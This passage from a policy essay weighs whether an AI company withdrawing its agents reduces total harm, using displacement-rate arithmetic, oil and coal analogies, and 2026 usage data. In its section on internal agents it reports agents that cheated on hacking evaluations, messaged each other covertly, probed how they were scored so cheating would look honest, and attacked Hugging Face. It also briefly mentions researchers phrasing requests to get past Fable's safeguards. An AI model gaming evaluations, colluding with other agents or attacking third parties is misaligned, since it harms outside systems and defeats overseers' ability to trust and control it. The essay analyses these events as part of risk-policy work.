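|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Finding and exploiting a flaw draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. Someone with enough computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

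The substitution objection also applied to Moonshot's restraint. V4.1-Flash had been available for download since September, scored higher on the test, and was much cheaper to run than Kimi K3. An attacker who found K3.1 Pro disappointing could use V4.1-Flash instead.

### Would restraint by a leader slow them too?

Developers of open-weight models learn from the leading companies, but this comparison has so far assumed that their models would improve at the same rate whatever the leaders did. If these developers depend heavily on the leaders, a company that stopped offering agents would also slow the improvement of the open-weight models that would replace its own.

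Developers can learn from a competitor's model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. To distil an agent, a developer would have the leader's model carry out many thousands of tasks, record every command and result, and train its own model to produce the same steps. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules paid it about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and some outside experts attribute much of those customers' use to distillation. These payments don't show how much any particular open-weight model gained.

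Closing Claude Code would not stop this, because a distiller can run Claude in its own scaffold. Even if Anthropic managed to ban that too, the distiller could use OpenAI's or Google's models.

Developers can also copy an idea once someone else has shown that it works. Moonshot's coding agent, Kimi Code, and Meta's, Muse Code, both came after Claude Code. If the leading company withdrew its agents now, developers would still know that coding agents work and that people pay for them. The withdrawal could only delay the copying of ideas that the company had not yet made public.

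Open-weight developers also seem able to make a lot of progress by themselves. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 in about three months, mostly by adding trial-and-error training in hundreds of kinds of task. This training doesn't require a competitor's answers, though they can give it a better starting point. K3.1 Pro also beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench by more than seven points, which would be hard to explain if Moonshot had only imitated Astra.

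Hacking offers something closer to a test, because Anthropic did hold back a model with advanced hacking abilities. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, so Zhipu could not buy access and copy its outputs. About four months later, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 still came out with strong abilities of the same kind. The delay was useful, since the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Zhipu could have learned from other models on sale in the meantime, so the episode doesn't prove that it developed these abilities without relying on the leading companies' models.

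Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking, compared with four months in general. Leading companies restrict hacking more than any other ability, so the longer lag would be consistent with withholding slowing the followers. But the strict version of the general estimate is six months, so much of the difference could come from the method. Some open-weight developers also hold back hacking skill on purpose, as Moonshot's data removal shows.

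One leader's withdrawal would probably slow open-weight developers only a little, because they need just one good model to learn from. At most, they would lose the leader's advantage over the next-best closed supplier, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months among American companies. If all the frontier developers held back, open-weight developers would lose far more of what they now copy and would have to rely much more on their own research.

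## When does one company's withdrawal lower the total risk?

When a company withdraws an agent, it prevents the harm the agent would have caused, but its users' move to substitutes creates new harm. Total risk falls only if the new harm is smaller than the harm prevented. This depends on the displacement rate, which is the share of the agent's use that moves to other suppliers, and on relative harm, which is the substitute's expected harm per unit of use divided by the withdrawn agent's.

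### The accounting

Suppose customers give an agent Q tasks a year and each task causes expected harm h. The harm is an average over good and bad outcomes. If one task in a thousand destroys $5,000 worth of data and the rest do no damage, h is $5. Before the withdrawal, the agent causes total harm of Q × h. Afterwards, a share d of the tasks moves to substitutes that cause harm h′ per task, for a total of Q × d × h′. The difference is

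change in harm = Q(d·h′ − h).

Harm therefore falls only if d·h′/h is below 1, or in words, if the displacement rate multiplied by the relative harm is below 1.

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. The withdrawn agent handled 100 tasks with a harm of 1 each, and 80 percent of those tasks move elsewhere.

| Harm per task of the substitute (h′) | Harm before | Harm after | Change |
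|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 120 | +20 |

If 80 percent of the tasks move to a substitute, the withdrawal raises the total risk when the substitute is over 25 percent more harmful per task. If only half of the tasks moved, the substitute would have to be more than twice as harmful. If 95 percent moved, a substitute about 5 percent more harmful would be enough.

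Users also move to different products, and a minority of them can determine whether total harm rises or falls. If 60 of the 80 displaced tasks go to a rival's product that is as safe as the old one, and 20 go to a poorly protected agent that is three times as harmful per task, each product causes 60 units of harm. Total harm rises from 100 to 120, even though three quarters of the displaced tasks are as safe as before.

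Under this formula, the safer a company's agents are than the alternatives, the more likely its withdrawal is to raise total harm. Withdrawal by the most careless seller would almost certainly help. A company that believes its agents are the safest on sale therefore has a weaker case for withdrawing them than its competitors do, at least when considering harm to and by customers.

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of withdrawal because it counts the 20 tasks that don't move as harmless. People will still do some of them by hand or with a chatbot, and they make mistakes too. If those 20 tasks caused a harm of 0.2 each, the saving in the table's second row would shrink from 20 to 16.

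### What happens when someone leaves oil in the ground

Energy economists have long studied the same problem, because a government that closes an oil field wants to know how much of the lost oil other producers will replace. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent calculation. It combines "market leakage", its term for the displacement rate, with the emissions of the replacement oil relative to those of the oil withheld.

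They derive the displacement rate from supply and demand. Closing a field pushes up the price of oil, which leads other producers to pump more and consumers to use less, until supply and demand match again. Their equations imply that

d = e_S / (e_S + e_D),

where e_S is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price goes up by 1 percent, and e_D is the percentage by which consumers cut back. If producers raised output by 2 percent and consumers cut back by 0.5 percent, d would be 2 divided by 2.5, or 0.8. It reaches 1 only if consumers ignore the price altogether, or if producers can supply any extra amount without charging more. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil.

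They then ran 1.53 million simulations, varying these responses and drawing on emissions data for 586 oil and gas fields. Emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of the simulations. In their central estimates, withholding a barrel saves 40 to 50 percent of the emissions the barrel would have caused, so d·h′/h is 0.5 to 0.6.

The emissions saved by withholding oil from Canada's oil sands depend on how much of it is replaced and how dirty the replacement is. A barrel of this oil causes about 650 kilograms of emissions. If other oil sands supply the replacement, withholding the barrel saves about 280 kilograms, which implies a displacement rate of about 0.57. If the replacement comes from the world's fields in proportion to their output, the saving rises to 350 kilograms, because average oil is cleaner. Withholding oil could raise emissions in a few unusual cases, if much dirtier oil replaced relatively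 clean oil. Similarly, a careful AI company's withdrawal could raise the total risk if its customers moved to a careless company.

These results come from a model, because nobody can observe one producer replacing another's barrels of oil. Researchers have more direct evidence on carbon leakage, the rise in emissions elsewhere when a country tightens its own climate policy. They express it as a share of the emissions saved at home, so a leakage rate already combines displacement with relative harm. In the OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025) estimated leakage from trade in manufactured goods. The median rate was about 3 percent and the average was 14 percent, with higher rates for small open economies and for metals. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, found that leakage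 through trade offset around 13 percent of the emission cuts at cement and steel plants.

Forecasts tend to be higher. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 25 modelling studies and found an average leakage rate of 27 percent, with estimates from −8 to 90 percent. A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere fell too, which can happen when cleaner technology spreads to countries outside the scheme.

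All of these averages are far below 100 percent, mainly because a substitute usually costs more or takes time to supply, and some buyers do without. The figure for AI agents would probably be higher. A withdrawal removes the product completely, whereas a carbon price leaves the steelworks open and encourages it to become cleaner. The shop's programmer can also install another coding agent in minutes, while a competing steelmaker may need years to build a new plant.

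Supply is also more flexible. Once a company has trained a model, each additional customer costs about the same to serve until the company runs short of computing power. This is close to the case in which d reaches 1. An AI company that gives up rented computing capacity also returns it to a market where its rivals can rent it, whereas an oil company that closes a field leaves the oil underground.

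On the demand side, however, some customers will drop a task if the best agent for it disappears, because agents aren't interchangeable like barrels of oil. For example, a customer with ten-hour jobs may find that no open-weight model can do them reliably. The energy research is a good reason not to assume that d equals 1, but we can't use it to estimate d for agents. Data on what users did after an AI product disappeared would be better evidence.

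The size of the group that holds back matters too. Chen and colleagues estimate that leakage falls by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10 percent of the world's emissions that a scheme covers. They cite a model by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through industrial competition would fall from 28 to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's efforts. The equivalent in AI would be OpenAI and Google joining Anthropic in withdrawing their agents. Customers would then be left with products that are months behind, and more of them would probably do without.

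### The coal companies' defence

Mining companies have raised the substitution objection in court many times, arguing that if their mine doesn't sell the coal, another one will. Lawyers call this "market substitution" and critics call it the "drug dealer's defence". It has often succeeded. Pursuit's *Climate change in court* describes a 2016 decision in which an Australian federal judge was not persuaded that the huge Carmichael mine would have any net effect on global emissions. *Gloucester Resources case*, an online summary of a later judgment, lists eight Australian disputes since 2005 in which governments or courts accepted some version of the argument.

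In that later judgment, from 2019, Brian Preston, the chief judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, rejected this argument. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years in a valley north of Sydney. Its expert predicted that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Preston replied that this was uncertain. Whether other coal replaced the company's would depend on demand, other sources of supply and price differences, and the court could not assume full replacement without evidence of these. He cited a 2017 ruling in which a US appeals court called a similar assumption "irrational" because it contradicted basic supply and demand.

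Preston also objected that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because someone else might cause it. This is a moral argument and would hold even if d were 1. Climate was only an additional reason for refusing the mine, which Preston would have refused anyway for its effects on the landscape and the community.

In *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (2022), Waratah Coal argued that approving its Queensland mine would be good for the climate because the coal it planned to export to Southeast Asia would displace dirtier coal. In terms of the formula, it claimed that h′ was higher than h. The Land Court of Queensland rejected this argument. It accepted that the mine might displace other coal, but found that this coal would most likely be of similar quality, with similar emissions, and recommended that the government refuse the mine.

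If h′ equals h, withdrawal lowers the total harm whenever the displacement rate is below 1, and for a large enough project even a small percentage reduction matters. Both sides agreed that burning Waratah's coal would emit 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If other mines had replaced 90 percent of that coal, refusing the project would still have prevented 158 million tonnes of emissions.

The outcomes of these cases depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. Judges who required evidence of substitution usually found it insufficient, while those who presumed substitution approved the mines. An AI company that defends its agent sales by pointing to competitors is making the same two factual claims and should be able to support both: that its customers would switch to other agents, and that those agents would be at least as harmful.

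In October 2026 Australia's High Court overturned the approval of another mine expansion on a different ground. The planning commission had not considered conditions that would minimise emissions, including those from burning the coal overseas, as Drugmand (2026) reports in *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*. An AI company could likewise put conditions on its agent instead of withdrawing it. In the worked example with equally harmful substitutes, withdrawing the agent reduces harm from 100 to 80. Making the agent 20 percent less harmful would achieve the same reduction if the company's customers stayed.

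### How dangerous are the substitutes?

Relative harm is harder to estimate for agents than for coal, because AI companies don't publish a measure as simple as kilograms of carbon dioxide per tonne. Few agents have published safety evaluations, so a customer, or a company considering withdrawal, usually has no test results to compare.

The clearest comparison between suppliers concerns misuse. In the Anthropic tests by Fasano and colleagues, Claude's safeguards held while those of GLM-5.3 usually failed, which suggests that the relative harm is very high when an attacker switches from Claude to GLM-5.3. But the tests provide little evidence about how often either agent makes a damaging mistake for an honest user.

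OpenAI has compared its own models under different settings, which helps to separate the danger of a model from the danger of the software around it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems while working on hacking exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and scaffold that ChatGPT customers get.

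The test used unusually difficult hacking exercises, so the difference would probably be less than a hundredfold when an agent repairs the tax fault. It also measured OpenAI's own safeguards, and the company has an interest in showing that they work. Still, such a large effect suggests that relative harm depends heavily on how a customer replaces the lost agent. A customer who moves from Claude Code to Codex gets another finished product from a company that monitors its agents, while one who puts a simple scaffold around a downloaded model may get none of those protections, even if the model behaves just as well.

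### Four kinds of harm

Honest programmers and criminals won't react to a withdrawal in the same way, so a single displacement rate for all agent use would hide important differences. The table gives rough judgements for four kinds of harm, based on the evidence so far.

| Kind of harm | Displacement rate | Relative harm | Likely effect of one company's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in customers' hands | High | Near 1 at another leading company, probably higher for home-made agents | Small, in either direction |
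| Deliberate misuse | Very high | High if the withdrawn agent had strong safeguards | None, or a slight increase |
| Loss of control | High | Below 1 while substitutes are weaker, above 1 if their makers are careless | A short delay at best |
| Faster competition | High for closed rivals, much lower for cheap open-weight models | Near 1 | A modest reduction |

**Accidents.** Suppose the agent that repairs the tax fault also writes a script to refund past customers, and the script pays everyone twice. Most programmers who lost such an agent would replace it, because they have several similar products to choose from. If nearly all of them chose another leading company's product, the number of accidents would fall a little, because some work would go back to people. The minority who build their own agent are the source of added risk, because they may lose the automatic checks on dangerous commands,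 and a weaker model will fail more often at the same task. But they might trust a weaker model less and give it shorter tasks, which would reduce the harm.

**Deliberate misuse.** Criminals have a strong reason to find a replacement and don't care about its maker's reputation. If 5 of every 100 attempted attacks succeeded with a well-protected agent and 60 succeeded with an unprotected one, relative harm would be 12, and withdrawing the protected agent would increase successful attacks if more than one attacker in twelve switched. These figures are invented, but the gap that Fasano and colleagues found between Claude and GLM-5.3 makes a large ratio believable.

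The increase would probably be small, though, because anyone whom Claude's safeguards have stopped can already download GLM-5.3, and many of those who would switch have presumably done so. An attacker who switches gets a model that is several months behind in hacking, which lowers relative harm somewhat. People who defend computer systems would lose a good tool, unless the company kept supplying it to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

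**Loss of control.** The formula fits loss of control badly because it assumes that harm grows steadily with use, as accidents do. A catastrophe could come from a single system, wherever it runs, so the number of frontier developers may matter more than the number of tasks their customers run. If five developers each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 4.9 percent. If one of them stopped all frontier AI work, it would fall to about 3.9 percent. If that developer only stopped selling agents, it would remove just the part of its 1 percent that came from customers' use.

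A weaker substitute might be safer at first, because a less capable agent can do less damage if it misbehaves, but that advantage would not last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computing. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the attack. Open-weight models are about three months behind in general ability, so a withdrawal could delay customers' access to a dangerous capability by a few months, or by less if a closed rival already had it. That delay would help only if someone used it to improve safety.

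**Faster competition.** Sales of agents help pay for the next generation of models. If a customer moves $1,000 of yearly spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, the industry has about as much money for training as before. If the customer moves to an open-weight model that costs a tenth as much, the industry receives only $100, unless the customer spends the savings on running more agents. One company's withdrawal could therefore slow investment somewhat, even if other agents took over nearly every task. Rivals might also speed up or slow down in response, and their reaction could easily outweigh this effect.

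### The agents a company keeps for itself

The discussion so far has covered agents that customers use, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a developer's internal use of its own agents.

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on 898 hacking exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. Within days, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company unconnected to the exercises.

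METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could make their cheating look like honest work. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them, so the attack did not improve their scores. According to OpenAI, the agents entered dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

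Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which did not cover the company's safeguards or its response, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of both.

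The agents responsible for most of the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. If OpenAI had stopped selling agents a year earlier but kept testing them internally, the attack could have happened in much the same way.

Internal agents can also have weaker safeguards than the ones a company sells. In its tests, OpenAI did not apply all of the safeguards that customers get, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It monitored the reasoning of most internal coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

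People missed warnings as well. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages, but the staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, and the staff on duty traced it to the agents but decided not to stop the evaluation. A customer whose agent behaved like this would have complained or cancelled, but inside the company the decision was up to employees who wanted the test results.

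If a company also runs I tasks internally, each with expected harm g, then its total harm is Q × h + I × g. Withdrawing the product reduces the first term but may increase the second. Suppose the company in the worked example also runs 10 internal tasks with a harm of 5 each, because they involve more powerful models and fewer safeguards. Withdrawing its product prevents 20 units of harm if the substitutes are equally harmful. But if the company then gives its researchers some of the computing power that customers no longer use, and internal tasks rise from 10 to 14, the additional 20 units of harm cancel the benefit. Anthropic would be under pressure to do something like this because it has long-term computing contracts.

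A company that makes its internal use safer doesn't face the same displacement problem. When Anthropic closes a product, its customers can switch to OpenAI, but its internal tests don't move to a rival. For internal use d is 0, and every reduction in harm counts in full, unless the extra caution slows the company's research so much that less careful developers overtake it. OpenAI made several such changes after the attack. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in training or evaluation. When the most serious alarms go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

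Other companies have reason to do the same. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He argues that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

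## Where did users go when an AI product was withheld or withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, three days after launch. The model was unavailable for 19 days, and what customers used in the meantime is the most direct evidence available on the displacement rate. The episode is an imperfect test of voluntary restraint because Anthropic acted under orders, lost only one model while its agents kept running, and told customers it was trying to bring the model back. Other episodes from 2026 cover some of the situations this one doesn't.

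### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to phrase requests that got around Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

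On Friday, June 12, the government responded with an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this was apparently the first time the US government had made a company take an AI product off the market. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day.

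The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, as Anthropic told customers on the first evening (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A programmer who had been using Fable to repair the shop's tax fault could therefore switch to an older Claude model, Opus 4.8, without changing supplier. This limits what the episode can show about displacement, because the displacement rate counts only people who went to a competitor or to an open-weight model.

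Some users stopped their work instead of moving it to another product. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a development project that Fable had been making solid progress on. The older Opus models were much less accurate at it, so the work halted, at least for a while.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

The most detailed usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, added up how much text users sent to each company's models each week in June. The table shows each company's share in the week before Fable's launch, the launch week, and the last full week of the suspension. Fable was available for about half the launch week.

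| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Relative change from launch week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −15% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −10% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −28% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −20% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −16% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +6% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +55% |
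| Zhipu (GLM-5.2 only) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | new |

The post concludes that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 took Anthropic's share. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that came out on June 16, four days after the order, at a tenth of Fable's price. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it ranked second to Opus 4.8 on three tests of coding jobs lasting several hours. It would have been an attractive alternative even without the order.

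The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. About half of Anthropic's 3.1-point fall reversed its gain from the launch week. MiniMax, Tencent and Google lost a larger fraction of their share than Anthropic did, even though no government had switched off any of their models. Anthropic's loss could be the ordinary effect of a new competitor taking share from nearly everyone. The comparison is rough because MiniMax and Tencent sell cheap models that compete with GLM-5.2 more directly than Claude does, so one would expect them to lose more.

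Daily figures in the same post give a better reason for doubt. Before the order, Zhipu's older model, GLM-5.1, received about 63 billion tokens a day. Zhipu's traffic fell to 42 billion on the following Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and was only 50 billion on Monday, a working day. It should have jumped that weekend if people who had lost Fable were rushing to Zhipu. Zhipu's total traffic surged only after it announced GLM-5.2 on Tuesday, reaching 262 billion that day and 600 billion the next before settling at around 330 billion. Some of the new users may still have been former Fable users who had been waiting for a good enough model.

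The weekly shares also seem to leave out GLM-5.1, which is why Zhipu starts at zero. With that older model included, Zhipu's share of traffic rose from a little over 1 percent in the launch week to about 7 percent, a gain closer to six points than seven.

OpenAI's gain is easier to connect with the suspension. Its share rose by 1.6 points, about half of what Anthropic lost. OpenAI had a strong closed model, GPT-5.5, on sale and made no comparable launch during those weeks. But it started from a very small base on OpenRouter, and its share had already moved by half a point the week before.

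Anthropic's total traffic fell by only 5 percent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable launched to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. That was still over a fifth more than in the week before the launch. Most of Anthropic's customers on OpenRouter evidently stayed and used its other models.

The OpenRouter figures put a rough limit on how much use went elsewhere. If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share of a growing market, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June. It fell short by 1 trillion, or 15 percent. If that whole shortfall was Fable use that had moved to other suppliers, the displacement rate depends on how much of Anthropic's traffic Fable would have carried. The rate was about 45 percent if Fable would have carried a third, and 100 percent if it would have carried only 15 percent. *Quantitative Analysis* charts Fable's daily traffic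 but gives no figures for it, and three days of launch traffic would be a poor guide to what Fable would have carried by late June. The OpenRouter figures therefore can't settle which rate is closer, but they do rule out a mass departure from Anthropic as a whole.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models, which is one reason to use a marketplace like this. According to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Chinese open models went from a small fraction of its traffic in March to more than half by the summer. That shift was well under way before the order. An ordinary business with a company-wide Claude subscription would have been slower to move.

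### What businesses paid for

Ramp, an American company that sells expense-management software, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June, the month of the suspension, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4 percent. The share paying OpenAI fell by 0.1 points to 39.5 percent. Anthropic's gains were smaller in the next two months, at 1.1 points in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and 0.34 points in August, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

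This measure counts customers, so it would miss a company that kept its Claude subscription but moved half of its programming to Codex. Revenue reflects more of such a shift. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July.

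Payment-card data suggest that OpenAI may have picked up some of the spending. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on transactions by the card company's customers, found that Anthropic "retook the lead" from OpenAI in July. If OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in June, the simplest explanation is that some customers moved their spending for a few weeks and then moved it back. But OpenAI could have taken the lead earlier, for reasons unrelated to Fable.

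Open-weight models gained much less among businesses in general than on OpenRouter. Ramp roughly estimates their use from payments to model-serving platforms, which host open-weight and Chinese models alongside others. In June, 5.8 percent of businesses that bought AI were paying such a platform, up from 4.5 percent in January. These businesses were heavy users, with median AI spending of $248 per employee, about 23 times the typical figure. Of the businesses on these platforms, 93.2 percent also paid Anthropic. Most used open-weight models as an addition, where they were good enough and cheap.

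Low use of Fable after its return helps explain why its absence did so little damage. In its first full month back, it accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending with the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens. Hammond reported that by late August businesses were spending more on Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than on Fable. An investor in Anthropic told Hammond that most people "don't need to operate at the frontier."

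If that investor is right, people who lose the best model mostly use the second best and hardly mind. A company that wants to reduce harm from its agents could therefore hold back its newest model at little cost and with little displacement. But the older and cheaper models handle most tasks, and they would go on causing most of the everyday accidents.

### Why a voluntary withdrawal would look different

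Fable had been on sale for only three days. The research firm Forrester, cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, judged that the direct loss was limited because companies had not yet built the model deeply into their work. A customer who has used Claude Code for a year and a half has scripts, habits and colleagues that depend on it, so losing it would be more disruptive and would give that customer a stronger reason to find a replacement at once.

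Customers also had reason to wait, because Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and told them it was working to restore access. They would have no such reason if a company withdrew a product out of conviction and said the decision was final, so the June figures probably understate how many users would go elsewhere after a deliberate withdrawal.

The government had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the obvious alternative, and Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way* describes its wide release as still imminent in early July. So for most of the suspension, nobody could buy a rival product of the same class. If GPT-5.6 had come out on June 13, many Fable users might have switched to it before July.

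*Quantitative Analysis* tracked discussion on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News over those weeks. At first, people were angry with the government and sympathised with Anthropic. By early July, complaints about Anthropic's own business decisions had overtaken that anger, particularly complaints about the usage limits and extra charges that came with the returning model. If the company had withdrawn Fable by choice, customers would not have had the government to blame first. The company might have earned some respect for acting on principle, but that would probably have been little consolation to customers whose projects had stopped.

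The episode may also have raised the displacement rate for the next withdrawal. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that vendors and security groups concluded that businesses should keep a second supplier ready, and that OpenRouter launched a service combining several models. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted there, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some jobs to GLM-5.2 and keep the rest where they were. A customer that already sends a tenth of its work to another model has tested the connection, trained its staff and signed the contract, so it can move the rest much more easily if its main supplier disappears.

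Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. It also found that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was disputing the order, so it had an interest in publishing these results. If they are accurate, the substitutes were about as dangerous as Fable for this particular use, and the order prevented almost none of it, because anyone who wanted to repeat the behaviour that alarmed the government could have used a model that stayed on sale throughout the suspension.

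### When an agent refuses the job

A company can also withhold an agent for particular tasks by having it refuse them. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer for signs of dangerous hacking. Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still finds nothing useful. The company acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. The version that returned in July blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

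Fable, though, passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, and notifies the user. The programmer repairing the tax fault might see a notice that a weaker model has taken over, and the repair would continue. If the user accepts the substitute, the displacement rate is zero because the request stays with Anthropic.

Users who don't accept an agent's refusal can take the job to Codex, and heavy users have the most reason to try. Podcast Digest's *The Supply and Demand of AI Tokens* summarises an interview with Dylan Patel, whose research firm SemiAnalysis went within four months from spending almost nothing on Claude Code to spending at a rate of $7 million a year, equal to 28 percent of its salary costs. A firm that spends this much will quickly notice when an agent starts turning down work, and can pay for an alternative the same day.

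Codex's rapid growth over the summer is consistent with an influx of frustrated Claude customers, but its totals can't show how many users left over refusals, because there were other reasons to switch. GPT-5.6 came out in the middle of that period and was both very capable and much cheaper than Fable. Anthropic also required that Fable customers' data be kept for 30 days, which Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond had hampered the model's adoption.

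If a company refuses the tasks most likely to cause harm instead of closing the product, most users have no reason to leave. Refusals drive away people whose requests look dangerous, including both criminals and security professionals doing legitimate work.

### Holding back a model before anyone has it

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders was voluntary, unlike the June suspension. The public had never had the model, so nobody lost access to it. The relevant measure is therefore how long it took someone else to offer the same thing.

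Anthropic itself was the first to sell a Mythos-class model to the public. It released Fable 5, which has added safeguards, two months after announcing Mythos (Sureka, *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, about three months after the Mythos announcement. Three days later, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, called GPT-5.6 Sol "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which had strong hacking abilities and which anyone could download.

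So Anthropic's restraint kept this class of model from the general public for two months, and could have done so for only about three before OpenAI released one. That limit might have been shorter if the government hadn't delayed GPT-5.6. The defenders used the time well, but a company acting alone can't expect a much longer head start.

Customers didn't turn away from Anthropic for withholding Mythos. In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), which cites Ramp's figures. Businesses were buying Claude Code and Anthropic's other models, and no rival had a model like Mythos that they could switch to. Withholding Mythos also didn't take away any workflow that customers already had.

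Anthropic was short of computing power and had planned to drop Fable from its subscriptions and charge for it by use. It postponed the change several times in July, then made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than two weeks of that competition made a modest limit on access too costly to keep. The decision was about price, not safety, but a safety limit with the same commercial cost would have faced the same pressure.

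### Refusing certain uses

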